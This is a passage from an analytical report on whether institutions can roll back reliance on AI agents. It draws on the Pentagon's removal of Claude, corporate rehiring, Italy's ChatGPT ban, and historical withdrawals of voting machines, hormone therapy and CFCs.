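Central authorities required departments to use Phoenix for payroll and subpostmasters to use Horizon for accounting. Firms that use AI agents can often choose among several suppliers, so they should find it easier than the Post Office did to replace a vendor, but not to roll back the automation.

The two cases also do not show how often automation becomes practically irreversible. Auditors, courts and parliaments investigate expensive failures, whereas an office that removes a bad system after a month may leave no public record. Some large withdrawals are well documented, such as the Dutch return from voting machines to paper ballots, but a collection of official inquiries will still overrepresent institutions that could not undo an automation.

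The loss of the fallback would probably be harder to date for AI agents. Canada's advisers received formal notices, which show when the loss began and ended. An institution that stops replacing clerks as they leave will have no such record. It would have to work out the date from its staffing records and from tests of whether the remaining clerks could still do the work.

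## What happened when institutions removed AI in 2025 and 2026?

Most of the institutions that made news by withdrawing AI in 2025 and 2026 did not give the work back to people. The US Defense Department replaced one supplier's model with models from other suppliers. Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia wanted more staff than planned, but kept their AI. The closest thing to a real withdrawal is Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT in 2023, before institutions had rebuilt much around the tool. There is now reasonable evidence about the cost of changing suppliers, but very little about whether an institution that depends on AI agents could do without them.

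### The Pentagon orders Claude out

In July 2025, the Defense Department gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth $200 million each. By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was still the only one of the most capable models on the department's classified networks, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026). A defense official said one key reason was that Claude was the easiest to run on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the department's cloud computing for warfighting.

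The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a ban on the company as a "supply-chain risk", a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries, and gave the department six months to remove Anthropic's products. The formal designation came on 3 March according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, or on 5 March according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Anthropic sued. A judge in San Francisco ruled for the company, an appeals court in Washington ruled for the department in September, and 17 former officials then asked the appeals court to rehear the case, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*.

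The military was using Claude in its war with Iran at the time. A person familiar with the work told CBS News that Claude's main task was to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and pick out patterns. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, said that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day, and that AI was doing analysis that used to take days. If he is right, the military was in the same position as the benefits office that takes on more claims than its clerks could decide. Even if its analysts were still in their jobs, they could not have kept up that pace without some AI.

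Other software depended on Claude. Palantir, a defense software company, supplies the military with the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters it used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software.

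It is less clear that Claude was working as an agent. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, says it was used more like a chatbot. She says it ran on top of existing software, appeared only in certain places and had no connection to weapons. But Pentagon developers had also built agents to search large amounts of data, and were frustrated that they might lose them. Some people probably used Claude as a chatbot and others as an agent. For many users, removing it would have meant losing an assistant but keeping the older software underneath, which makes this an easier case than removing an agent that runs a whole process.

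The department did not know how deep the integration went. Defense One reported that the department was asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's products. Contractors had the same difficulty, because software companies build on one another's products and a user may not realise that an application relies on Claude. So even if someone had published a level at which integration becomes dangerous, the department could not have said whether it had reached that level.

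### How long people expected it to take

Forecasts of the removal's timing differed by more than a year, and officials were generally more optimistic than contractors. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told a conference that workflows were very similar from one model to another, according to MeriTalk. In Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, was more cautious about the operations in Iran.

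| Who made the forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| People familiar with the dispute (Defense One) | At least three months to get a comparable tool on classified networks, and possibly twelve months or longer |
| Pete Hegseth, Defense Secretary | Six months to remove everything |
| Cameron Stanley, chief digital and AI officer (Bloomberg) | More than a month just to start the transition |
| Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security (Air Force Times) | 12 to 18 months to certify a new system in place of an old one |
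| Emil Michael, under secretary (MeriTalk) | Minimal disruption |

Part of the disagreement was about what "replacing Claude" meant. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is simple to take out one model and install another. It takes longer for staff to reconfigure the data they feed into the new model, check that it does what the military expects, and get security approval to use it on a classified system. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office in the Pentagon takes months.

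Users also had to relearn where the tool goes wrong, especially those who had customised their work the most. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones.

### Delays, exemptions and Excel

The deadline moved twice. The six months from Hegseth's announcement would have ended on 27 August. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote a memo that allowed 180 days, until 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that she issued a nearly identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September.

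The order also moved slowly down the hierarchy. The Air Force did not issue its own version, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July, asking them to report their use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that first learned of the requirement from this letter had less than eight weeks to comply, because more than four months had already passed. A plan that allows 180 days for a removal may therefore leave the people doing it with much less time.

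Some staff delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to build workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to move fully to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. Staff who expect management to change its mind have good reason to do as little as possible. Those who delayed were unwilling more than unable to remove Claude, but they still slowed the removal.

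Davies could also grant exemptions for critical work with "no viable alternative". Franklin Turner, a contracts lawyer, expected many requests, partly because contractors would struggle to prove that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic, according to Alper (2026), in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's most powerful model in April despite the ban, two sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Parts of the agency lost access to a later model, Mythos 5, in June, but DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, attributed that to limits set by the White House. At least for a time, the department kept using Anthropic's models in a field where it badly wanted them, so the overall removal looks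 easier than it would have been without exceptions.

One official told Reuters that staff were in some cases querying large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, where they had previously used Claude. Published accounts of the Pentagon's removal of Claude describe no other return to manual work. Some employees could still do the work the old way, but the official did not say how much slower it was or how long it lasted. Saunders expected productivity to fall.

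### Nine-tenths done by September

On 10 September, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers. He said the Maven work had moved months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If the department met that schedule, it finished about seven months after the announcement and a month after the original deadline.

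The 90% figure is an official's estimate, and Michael had already predicted a smooth change. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. If the remaining 10% contained the most heavily customised workflows, it could have required much more than a tenth of the work. The figure also covers only classified systems, so it excludes whatever contractors were still looking for in their own software.

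In his statement about Maven, "transitioned" could mean only that Palantir had put a new model into the system, or that it had also rebuilt the prompts and workflows its engineers had written with Claude Code, which could have taken much longer. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. Earlier in the year, a contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The models had changed in the meantime, so they could both be right, but neither gave a measurement of how well the work was going.

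Even with these doubts, the longest forecasts look too pessimistic. Saunders had allowed 12 to 18 months for certification alone, but most of the classified work had apparently moved in under seven months. His estimate was for replacing a whole system, though, and a new model inside an approved system may need less checking. The department may also have hurried the approvals to meet Hegseth's deadline.

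The department replaced its vendor, moving the work to models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI had announced an agreement to supply the classified networks. Nobody proposed that analysts go back to reading the reports themselves. The new contracts would not have helped if the department had needed to stop using language models altogether, for example because of a flaw common to all of them.

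The department concluded that it had relied too heavily on one supplier. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), Michael recalled a "whoa moment" when the Pentagon's leaders realised how dependent they were on one company, and he later called relying on a single model a mistake. But staff may well be losing the ability to work without any model. While the department was removing Claude, one official told Vincent that he would not see staff who brought him a product they hadn't run through AI at least once.

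Another official complained that the department's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, did not let him build agents or connect the AI to his inbox. Work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. At least on that platform, the department had not yet integrated AI to the depth at which agents should be hardest to remove.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Some companies have also rehired people after automating their jobs. A firm that rehires because it cut too many jobs may still keep the AI running, although commentators often describe rehiring as a retreat from AI.

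Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting so that customers could always reach a person.

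Klarna kept the assistant. That November, the company said it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, 22% more than in the original announcement. Klarna had changed what it offered customers who did not want to talk to a machine, but the assistant still did a large share of the work, so this is at most a mild form of narrowing.

Klarna also had an unusually good fallback because it bought much of its customer service from outsourcing firms. These firms employ hundreds of thousands of people and serve many other companies, so they had trained staff whether or not Klarna was paying for them. A benefits office cannot contract for examiners in this way. This fallback would be weaker if all the firms' clients automated at once, because the firms would then lay off staff.

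Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision faster. In July 2025, it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this before Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank apologised, admitted that it had not properly considered whether it needed the jobs, and told the 45 people they could stay.

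The bank did not announce that it was withdrawing the bot, and that same month it announced a partnership with OpenAI. But it restored its human fallback within weeks, while the people concerned were still available. Canada's government could have done the same with its pay advisers in late 2014 but not in 2016. The difference in outcome is partly due to the union, which had information from the phone lines that contradicted management's figures and could take it to a tribunal.

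The two cases show that firms sometimes overestimate how many people an AI system can replace, and that they can correct this cheaply if they notice soon enough. They don't show whether a firm could run its customer service without AI, because neither company tried.

### What managers tell surveys

Surveys suggest that second thoughts are common, but their questions rarely distinguish removing AI from rehiring people or cancelling a project. Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, surveyed more than 1,000 senior managers in 2025. It reported that 39% had made employees redundant because of AI, and 55% of those managers thought they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies.

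The second figure made headlines, but it applies only to firms that had cut jobs. As a share of the whole sample, it is about 21%. A "wrong decision" could also mean dismissing the wrong people or handling the process badly, and a manager could regret either without wanting to remove the AI. Orgvue also has an interest in the result, because its product is meant to help firms avoid such mistakes. That interest may have influenced which questions the company asked, though it is no reason to think the answers are false.

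S&P Global Market Intelligence, a research firm, found in 2025 that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. The average company had scrapped 46% of its trial projects before putting them into regular use. This is good evidence that many AI projects fail. But a firm that cancels a trial still has the staff and procedures it had before, so it loses little beyond the money already spent. Deployments that succeed could still become very hard to remove.

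To learn about rollback, researchers would have to survey firms that used an AI system in daily work for some minimum time and then stopped, and ask who or what does the work now. It would also help to survey firms that wanted to stop but did not. Practical irreversibility would appear in those firms, and a survey of withdrawals excludes them by design.

### Italy without ChatGPT

Institutions that choose to remove AI tend to remove the systems that are easiest to do without, so these cases are hard to learn from. A removal forced on everyone avoids this problem. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. Programmers in Italy lost access to it with almost no warning, while those in neighbouring countries kept it.

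*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used data from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, to compare the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools that disguise a user's location, which would have let them reach ChatGPT despite the ban.

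The quick recovery could therefore mean that programmers went back to their old methods within days, or that they found a way around the ban. The output data cannot distinguish between these explanations, so they don't show whether the old methods worked as a fallback or nobody needed them.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same two economists, reached a different result. It used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and measured the quality of code as well as the amount. Less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first study's finding that output halved probably deserves little weight now, since it was based on two days and a smaller group. The later result is also more believable because the tool had existed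 for four months, and beginners may have been spending much of their time on suggestions that did not work.

The main limitation of the ban as evidence about irreversibility is that ChatGPT was only four months old. In that time, hardly any employer could have stopped training programmers, dismissed those it had, or redesigned its work around the tool. Programmers had learned to code without ChatGPT and had worked that way until the previous autumn. In the benefits office example, this would be like turning off the agents while all 100 clerks still worked there. The ban shows that withdrawal causes little disruption at that stage, at least for people who can choose other tools, but it isn't safe to assume the same of a ban today. The ban also covered only ChatGPT, so programmers could still use GitHub's AI assistant.

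### Outages

AI services sometimes fail for a few hours, which lets researchers study what happens when people lose access unexpectedly. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that stock trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, and fell more for companies that had news just before or during them. Since investors don't choose when ChatGPT fails, this is fairly strong evidence that some of them relied on it to interpret news.

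The fall in trading shows that investors relied on ChatGPT, but not that they were unable to stop using it. An investor who expected the service back by the afternoon could wait instead of reading the announcement unaided or paying an analyst. The fall therefore combines people who could not do the work with people who preferred to postpone it. The second group would have gone back to work the next day if ChatGPT had disappeared for good. The diary study in which knowledge workers gave up language models for four days had a milder form of the same weakness, because the participants also knew when they would get them back.

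An outage can also make a fallback look better than it is. Suppose the agents in the benefits office fail for three days, a tenth of a month. The version of the office with 60 clerks falls 400 claims behind and the version with 10 falls 900 behind, but in both cases the agents can clear the backlog soon after they return. After several such failures, a manager might reasonably think the office copes well without its agents, even though either version would need years to work off its backlog if the agents stopped for good.

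## When have widely adopted technologies been withdrawn?

The Netherlands gave up voting machines that served almost all its voters, American women and their doctors abandoned most hormone therapy, and governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that once cooled nearly every household refrigerator. Of these, only the Dutch case is a rollback from near-universal use. In a lock-in model, such rollbacks are rare because anyone who gives up the technology while others keep it is worse off. The Dutch rollback was quick and cheap largely because the old method took little skill and the law still provided for it. Few AI agents do work that meets both conditions.

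### The Netherlands returns to paper ballots

Dutch law had allowed voting machines since 1965, and the government promoted electronic ones from 1994. By 2006, about 98% of voters lived in municipalities that had them, according to OSCE/ODIHR's *The Netherlands Parliamentary Elections 22 November 2006* (2007), a report by international election observers. In that year's local elections, only about 2% of voters used paper.

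Most of the voting machines used in the Netherlands came from the Dutch company Nedap. They stored votes in memory and kept no paper record. *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) describes how a campaign group obtained a few of them and took them apart. The group got one to play chess to show that the machines were ordinary computers. On 4 October 2006, seven weeks before a general election, it explained on national television that anyone who swapped a chip could make a machine miscount, perhaps without ever being detected. A radio receiver could also pick up signals from the display that revealed a person's vote.

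The Dutch intelligence service then found that the radio problem was much worse in touch-screen machines from another supplier, Sdu. Three weeks before the election, the minister suspended those machines, affecting about 10% of voters, including those in Amsterdam. Some districts received spare Nedap machines and others went back to paper. OSCE/ODIHR observers still judged that officials ran the election efficiently. The Netherlands had therefore tried out its fallback on a small scale, at very short notice, before having to rely on it everywhere.

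The other voting machines were withdrawn within a year. In September 2007, the official Election Process Advisory Commission said in *Voting with confidence* (2007) that it preferred paper because voters can understand and check it. A court ended the approval of Nedap's machines, which left none certified, according to *Netherlands*, an account by the US-based National Democratic Institute. On 21 October, the Netherlands withdrew the rules for approving machines. Without those rules, no machine could be approved or used for voting, according to a decree in the official gazette, Staatsblad (2007).

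The government had still hoped to keep some electronics. The commission had suggested one device to print the voter's choice on a paper ballot and another to count the ballots. The hardware would have cost about €60.9 million, excluding software and shielding against radio signals. A shielded prototype weighed almost 100 kg. Experts advised that officials would have to test every printer at least once every two years, and whenever somebody dropped or bumped it. In May 2008, the government rejected the printer and told parliament that paper voting would in principle be permanent (the interior ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2008).

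Writing off the old machines cost much less. *Jaarverslag en slotwet gemeentefonds 2008* (Bijleveld-Schouten and Bos, 2009) reports that the state paid municipalities €4.508 million for the remaining book value of their Nedap machines. The three types that the intelligence service tested included about 8,000 machines, according to the ministry's *Brief van de minister voor Bestuurlijke Vernieuwing en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2006). The payment therefore came to roughly €560 per machine, when a new one cost €5,000. The municipalities had already got most of the use they expected from the machines. The payment did not cover the extra work of counting by hand, which recurs at every election.

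Paper voting had survived as a fallback in law as well as in practice. The Dutch Elections Act still had detailed rules for paper ballots, while a lower-ranking decree covered the machines. An official inquiry by the Commissie Besluitvorming Stemmachines found that for two decades people had regarded voting machines as an addition to paper ballots, and that at times the machines had almost disappeared from polling stations.

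Counting ballots is also easy to divide among many people. The 2006 Dutch election produced 9.8 million valid votes, or about 1,100 for each of the country's roughly 9,000 polling stations. If each ballot took one person a minute, six people could count a station's votes in about three hours. They could learn the job that day, whereas a new disability examiner trains for about a year. Because the Netherlands holds elections about once a year, officials had months to prepare for the next one.

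The rollback has lasted, although municipalities complained from the start that hand counting was slow and prone to error. *MKBA Elektronisch stemmen tellen* (Van Doorn, Dümmer and colleagues, 2025), a cost-benefit study for the ministry, found few counting errors but a heavy workload for volunteers and officials. Counting machines in every polling station would cost €201.7 million over eight years and save €16.9 million. Even if civil servants had to do all the counting because no volunteers were left, the machines would still cost far more than they saved.

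### Hormone therapy after July 2002

Hormone therapy relieves symptoms of menopause such as hot flushes. By the 1990s, many doctors believed that it also protected women against heart disease, because heart disease was less common among women who took it. The Women's Health Initiative tested this belief in a randomised trial. In July 2002, its researchers stopped the part that tested oestrogen combined with progestin and reported that women taking the combination had higher risks of heart disease and breast cancer.

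*National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004) gives the US prescription counts:

| Period | Prescriptions a year |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 58 million |
| 1999 to June 2002 | About 90 million |
| 2003 (projected from figures up to July) | 57 million |

Prescriptions for Prempro, the main combined pill, fell by 66% between the first half of 2002 and the first half of 2003. Those for Premarin, which contains only oestrogen and was not the subject of the July results, fell by 33%. A separate survey of visits to doctors supports the overall fall from 90 million prescriptions to 57 million. *Changes in U.S. prescribing patterns of menopausal hormone therapy, 2001-2003* reports that visits with a hormone prescription fell by almost the same proportion, 36%, from 26.5 million to 16.9 million.

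Hormone therapy was never close to universal, so it is a weaker test of lock-in than the voting machines. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women* (Yang and Toriola, 2024) found that the share of postmenopausal women using it fell from 29.5% in 2001–2002 to 16.2% two years later and 4.7% in 2017–2020. The data came from a national health survey that checked the medicines in people's homes.

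Millions of women and their doctors decided separately to stop hormone therapy, without an order from any authority, and drug companies cut back their promotion. *Trends in menopausal hormone therapy use among postmenopausal women in South Korea* reports that similar declines followed in Australia, the United Kingdom, Spain and Canada. A woman's symptoms might return if she stopped, but she could stop on her own, and nobody had to be hired or trained.

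Stopping also harmed some people's health. A modelling study by Roth and colleagues, summarised in OBG Management's *What is the clinical and economic return on taxpayers' $260M investment* (2014), estimated that the trial led to 126,000 fewer cases of breast cancer and 76,000 fewer of cardiovascular disease, but 263,000 more fractures, because the hormones also protect bones. The trial's sponsor, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), cites a net return of $140 for every dollar spent on it. These figures come from a model, but cancer records do show a fall in breast cancer. *The Decrease in Breast Cancer Incidence in 2003 in the US* (2007) reports that incidence was 8.6% lower in 2004 than in 2001, and that the fall began in mid-2002. That is very soon for a cancer to respond, so the timing alone does not prove that the hormones were responsible.

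The withdrawal from hormone therapy probably went too far. Later research found that the risks depend on a woman's age, the type of hormone and the dose, and some women who stopped would have done better to continue. Use is now rising again. *Dana Sarnak, PhD, and Wen Shen, MD, on trends in menopause hormone therapy* (Sarnak, 2026) describes an analysis of 103,488 patients at Johns Hopkins, in which the prescription rate stayed at or below 28 per 1,000 through 2024 and reached 61 per 1,000 in early 2026. Prescribing was already climbing when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lifted its most serious warning in November 2025. *Surging demand for menopause patches prompts FDA action* (Miller, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the FDA was working with manufacturers to relieve shortages of hormone patches. Demand can recover faster than supply, and an institution that wants to return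 to human clerks faces the same difficulty.

### A timetable for chlorofluorocarbons

CFCs look much more like a locked-in technology. Manufacturers had designed refrigerators, car air conditioners and insulating foams around them, and repair technicians knew how to handle them. The UN's Ozone Secretariat puts world consumption in 1986 at about 1.1 million tonnes, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone.

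The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978, because other propellants were available, but CFCs remained in refrigerators and many other products. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

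The 1987 Montreal Protocol originally required industrial countries only to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. Governments agreed in 1990 to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1 January 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund paid for much of their conversion to substitutes. Full withdrawal took about eight years from signature in industrial countries and 22 in developing ones, with exemptions for a few uses such as asthma inhalers.

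When governments signed the treaty, no good substitute for CFCs in refrigerators was on the market. The phase-out timetable meant chemical companies could be confident that a substitute would sell, and they developed one. The treaty also barred members from importing CFCs from non-members, so staying out became less attractive as more countries joined. In terms of the lock-in models, the treaty created increasing returns to abandoning CFCs, of the same kind that had helped CFCs spread.

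The treaty restricted production and trade but allowed people to keep using equipment they already owned, such as old refrigerators, until it wore out. A regulator could treat AI agents similarly by banning new deployments first and giving institutions several years to rebuild their staff. That would help the benefits office with 10 clerks, which could manage a gradual stop but not a sudden one. It would not help if the agents had a fault too dangerous to leave in place.

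*The Right Choice at the Right Time*, a 1997 study for the Canadian government, estimated the worldwide cost of protecting the ozone layer at $235 billion up to 2060 and the avoided damage to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion, not counting any health benefits. Most of the avoided damage was still in the future, so both totals rest on long-range assumptions.

When CFCs were phased out, manufacturers moved to other chemicals, so nobody had to give up refrigeration. Some of the substitutes turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, which governments later had to restrict as well. The phase-out is therefore closer to vendor replacement than to rollback. It shows that a central timetable can remove a particular product from an entire industry, but it provides little evidence about whether the industry could have done without any product of that kind.

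### What the lock-in models leave out

| | Dutch voting machines | Hormone therapy in the US | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak use | Municipalities with about 98% of voters | 29.5% of postmenopausal women | Nearly all household refrigerators |
| Trigger | A television broadcast in October 2006 | Trial results in July 2002 | The Antarctic ozone loss reported in 1985 |
| Time to withdraw | About a year | 37% fewer prescriptions within about a year, but never complete | About 8 years in industrial countries, 22 in developing ones |
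| Estimated cost | €4.5 million in write-offs, plus hand counting | 263,000 more fractures, alongside fewer cancers and less heart disease | $235 billion up to 2060 |
| What took over | Paper ballots | No treatment, or lower doses | Other chemicals |

A high adoption share alone is not evidence of lock-in. In the models, a technology locks in when its advantage grows with the number of users, and the advantages of voting machines and hormone treatment hardly did. A Dutch municipality could count paper ballots whatever its neighbours used, and hormone treatment worked no better for a woman when other women also took it. In the threshold equation, r would be close to zero in both cases. When r is that low, a technology that becomes worse than the alternative declines from any share below 100%, even 98%, so both withdrawals are consistent with the models.

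CFCs did have increasing returns, through shared equipment designs and technicians' training. Their withdrawal depended on an authority that could move all users together. Arthur's model doesn't allow for a treaty, because its users choose one at a time and never negotiate. The Dutch government could also act for everyone at once, but the fall in hormone prescriptions shows that such an authority isn't always necessary, since users who don't depend on each other can stop using a technology separately.

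The models also omit what happens to the old method. Paper voting was still provided for in law and needed few specialists. Stopping hormones required no new capacity. The Canadian government, by contrast, had already dismissed many of the people who could run its old payroll system when the replacement, Phoenix, failed.

The most consistent feature of the three cases is evidence of danger that convinced people with the power to act. The danger did not have to be visible to users. It took a large trial to show that the pills slightly raised women's risk of cancer, because no woman could tell this from her own experience. The Dutch campaigners demonstrated a weakness without showing that an election had been rigged. In Britain, many subpostmasters suffered directly from Horizon's faults, but the Post Office did not believe them. A risk that an independent group can demonstrate may therefore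 be more likely to lead to a withdrawal than a harm that is obvious to its victims.

How often a task comes up determines how long an institution has to prepare a replacement. A payroll office has two weeks, and a polling station has about a year. Many women stopped hormone therapy quickly even though it was a daily treatment, because nothing had to be ready to take its place.

All three technologies were withdrawn, so these cases cannot show how often the conditions are enough for withdrawal. A proper test would also need technologies that stayed in use despite a surviving fallback and a known danger.

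### A hospital, a bank and a tax office

Suppose a hospital uses AI agents to sort referrals and book treatment, a bank uses them to screen payments for fraud, and a tax office uses them to assess returns. The table gives each institution's most likely position after several years of heavy use.

| | Hospital | Bank | Tax office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a fallback survived? | Partly, since doctors remain but booking staff may not | Only if the bank kept its older fraud software | Only if it kept enough trained assessors |
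| Could one authority stop all such agents? | Perhaps, if a health regulator has power over administrative systems | Yes, within one country | Yes, since the government runs the office |
| Would harm be easy to see? | Mostly in statistics | Blocked payments would be, missed fraud less so | Excessive bills would be, tax left uncollected less so |
| Is there a substitute without AI? | People, for most of the work | Fixed rules, which probably catch less fraud | People, and fixed rules for simple returns |
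| Can the work wait? | Often not | Not for more than moments | Often for weeks or months |

The bank would find it hardest to return the work to people. If its agents screen a million payments a day and a person needs two minutes for each, the bank would need more than 4,000 people working eight-hour days. Its only realistic fallback is older software. If it keeps that software running and up to date, it could switch over within hours and accept more fraud for a while. If a banking supervisor ordered every bank in the country to switch, none would lose customers to a domestic rival, because they would all become slower or less accurate at the same time.

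Doctors and nurses remain responsible for patients and do much of their training without agents, which is why the Stanford endoscopy unit could easily stop using its AI detection system. A hospital that has let go of the staff who sorted referrals would find it harder to stop using agents for that work, because a patient with a suspected cancer can't wait for the hospital to hire replacements. A good way for hospitals to detect hidden harm is to assign patients at random to be handled with or without agents, as the hormone trial assigned women to take hormones or a placebo. This would also keep some staff in practice.

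The tax office comes closest to the Dutch case. Many returns arrive once a year, and one government controls both the agents and the deadlines, so it could extend the deadlines in an emergency. But an assessor who handles complicated business accounts needs much more training than someone who counts ballots. The office could probably move simple returns back to older software within one season and still be unable to audit large companies for years. Keeping its most specialised assessors would therefore better protect its ability to work without agents than keeping the same number of general clerks.

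None of the three meets all the conditions that made the Dutch withdrawal so easy. The institutions with the most reason to use agents rarely have work that is occasional, easily divided and quick to learn. Where such work does exist, such as an annual stocktake or a one-off survey, a high adoption share should cause little concern.

### Can AI make it cheaper to leave?

So far, how hard it has been to leave a system has depended on the old system and the institution's staff. But AI agents can read and rewrite software, which could make any system easier to leave, including one built on another AI. If so, histories of lock-in from before 2023 would make agents seem harder to remove than they will be.

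In the benefits office, an agent might first read the old program and list the rules it applies, including those that nobody wrote down. Staff would check the list. The agent would then write new code, move the records across and run both systems on several years of past claims, and staff would investigate every claim on which the two disagree. Much of the cost of replacing old software comes from finding out what it does. Agents can do this quickly, and people can check their work by comparing results.

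Google has used AI for narrower changes of this kind. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out over twelve months. A language model generated about 74% of the code changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations. Google knew this code well and could test it. Moving a payroll like Canada's, with years of incorrect records, would be much harder. Agents have improved considerably since that study, so the time saved on migrations like Google's is probably larger now.

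The Pentagon's removal of Claude provides evidence from 2026, though it concerns newer software. Most of the classified work had apparently moved off Claude within seven months, whether or not AI did much of the rewriting. This suggests that an institution can replace one model with another fairly quickly when it has to.

Faster software work helps an institution change suppliers more than it helps it return work to people, because software is usually the main obstacle only in the first case. Suppose the benefits office needs 12 months to change suppliers: nine to rewrite connections and move data, and three to test the result. If AI makes the rewriting and data transfer five times as fast, the total falls to 4.8 months. Returning the work to clerks would require similar software work, which the office could do while it recruited and trained staff. Under the earlier assumptions, recruiting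 and training would still take nine months if the office had kept 60 clerks and 15 months if it had kept 10.

| | Without AI | With AI doing the rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Changing suppliers | 12 months | 4.8 months |
| Returning to clerks, with 60 kept | 12 months | 9 months |
| Returning to clerks, with 10 kept | 15 months | 15 months |

AI saves the office with 60 clerks three months, but it saves the office with 10 no time because training staff takes longer than the software work. Faster migration therefore makes rollback easier, but mostly for institutions that have kept their staff.

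AI agents could also help staff learn the old procedure by reconstructing it from records and drafting a manual, or by tutoring recruits, provided that the tutoring makes them practise instead of giving them answers. AI could also keep older software usable as a fallback. A tool that could explain and repair the code of Canada's old payroll system might have let the government keep it running after the experts on it retired. This is probably the best reason to think that AI will make rollback easier, since some institutions could return to older software without rehiring everyone.

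How easily an institution can remove AI agents also depends on why it is removing them. Another supplier's agents can help to replace faulty ones, unless all the leading models share the fault. In that case, the institution would have reason to distrust any AI doing the migration. It could still use AI to write code that people test before it is used, which is safer than letting agents keep deciding claims, but the testing would make the migration slower.

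The agents that make it easier to leave an AI supplier also make it easier to retire the older software that an institution might have returned to. If the bank uses them to move its fraud checks onto a new AI system and then switches off the old rules, it can change AI suppliers faster than before, but it will no longer have the only system that could screen a million payments a day without AI.

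## Can a threshold be detected in the data on AI adoption?

No published series on AI adoption could reveal a threshold for rollback, because none records whether institutions could still do the work without AI. Surveys show fast growth, and a quarter of US firms now use AI, but the surveys don't establish how long the growth will last or where it will stop. In the reversals described so far, adoption share was a poor guide to how long it took to leave, and the state of the fallback was a better one. An institution can measure the state of its own fallback, and an agency with many similar offices could run an experiment to test for a threshold.

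### What the surveys count

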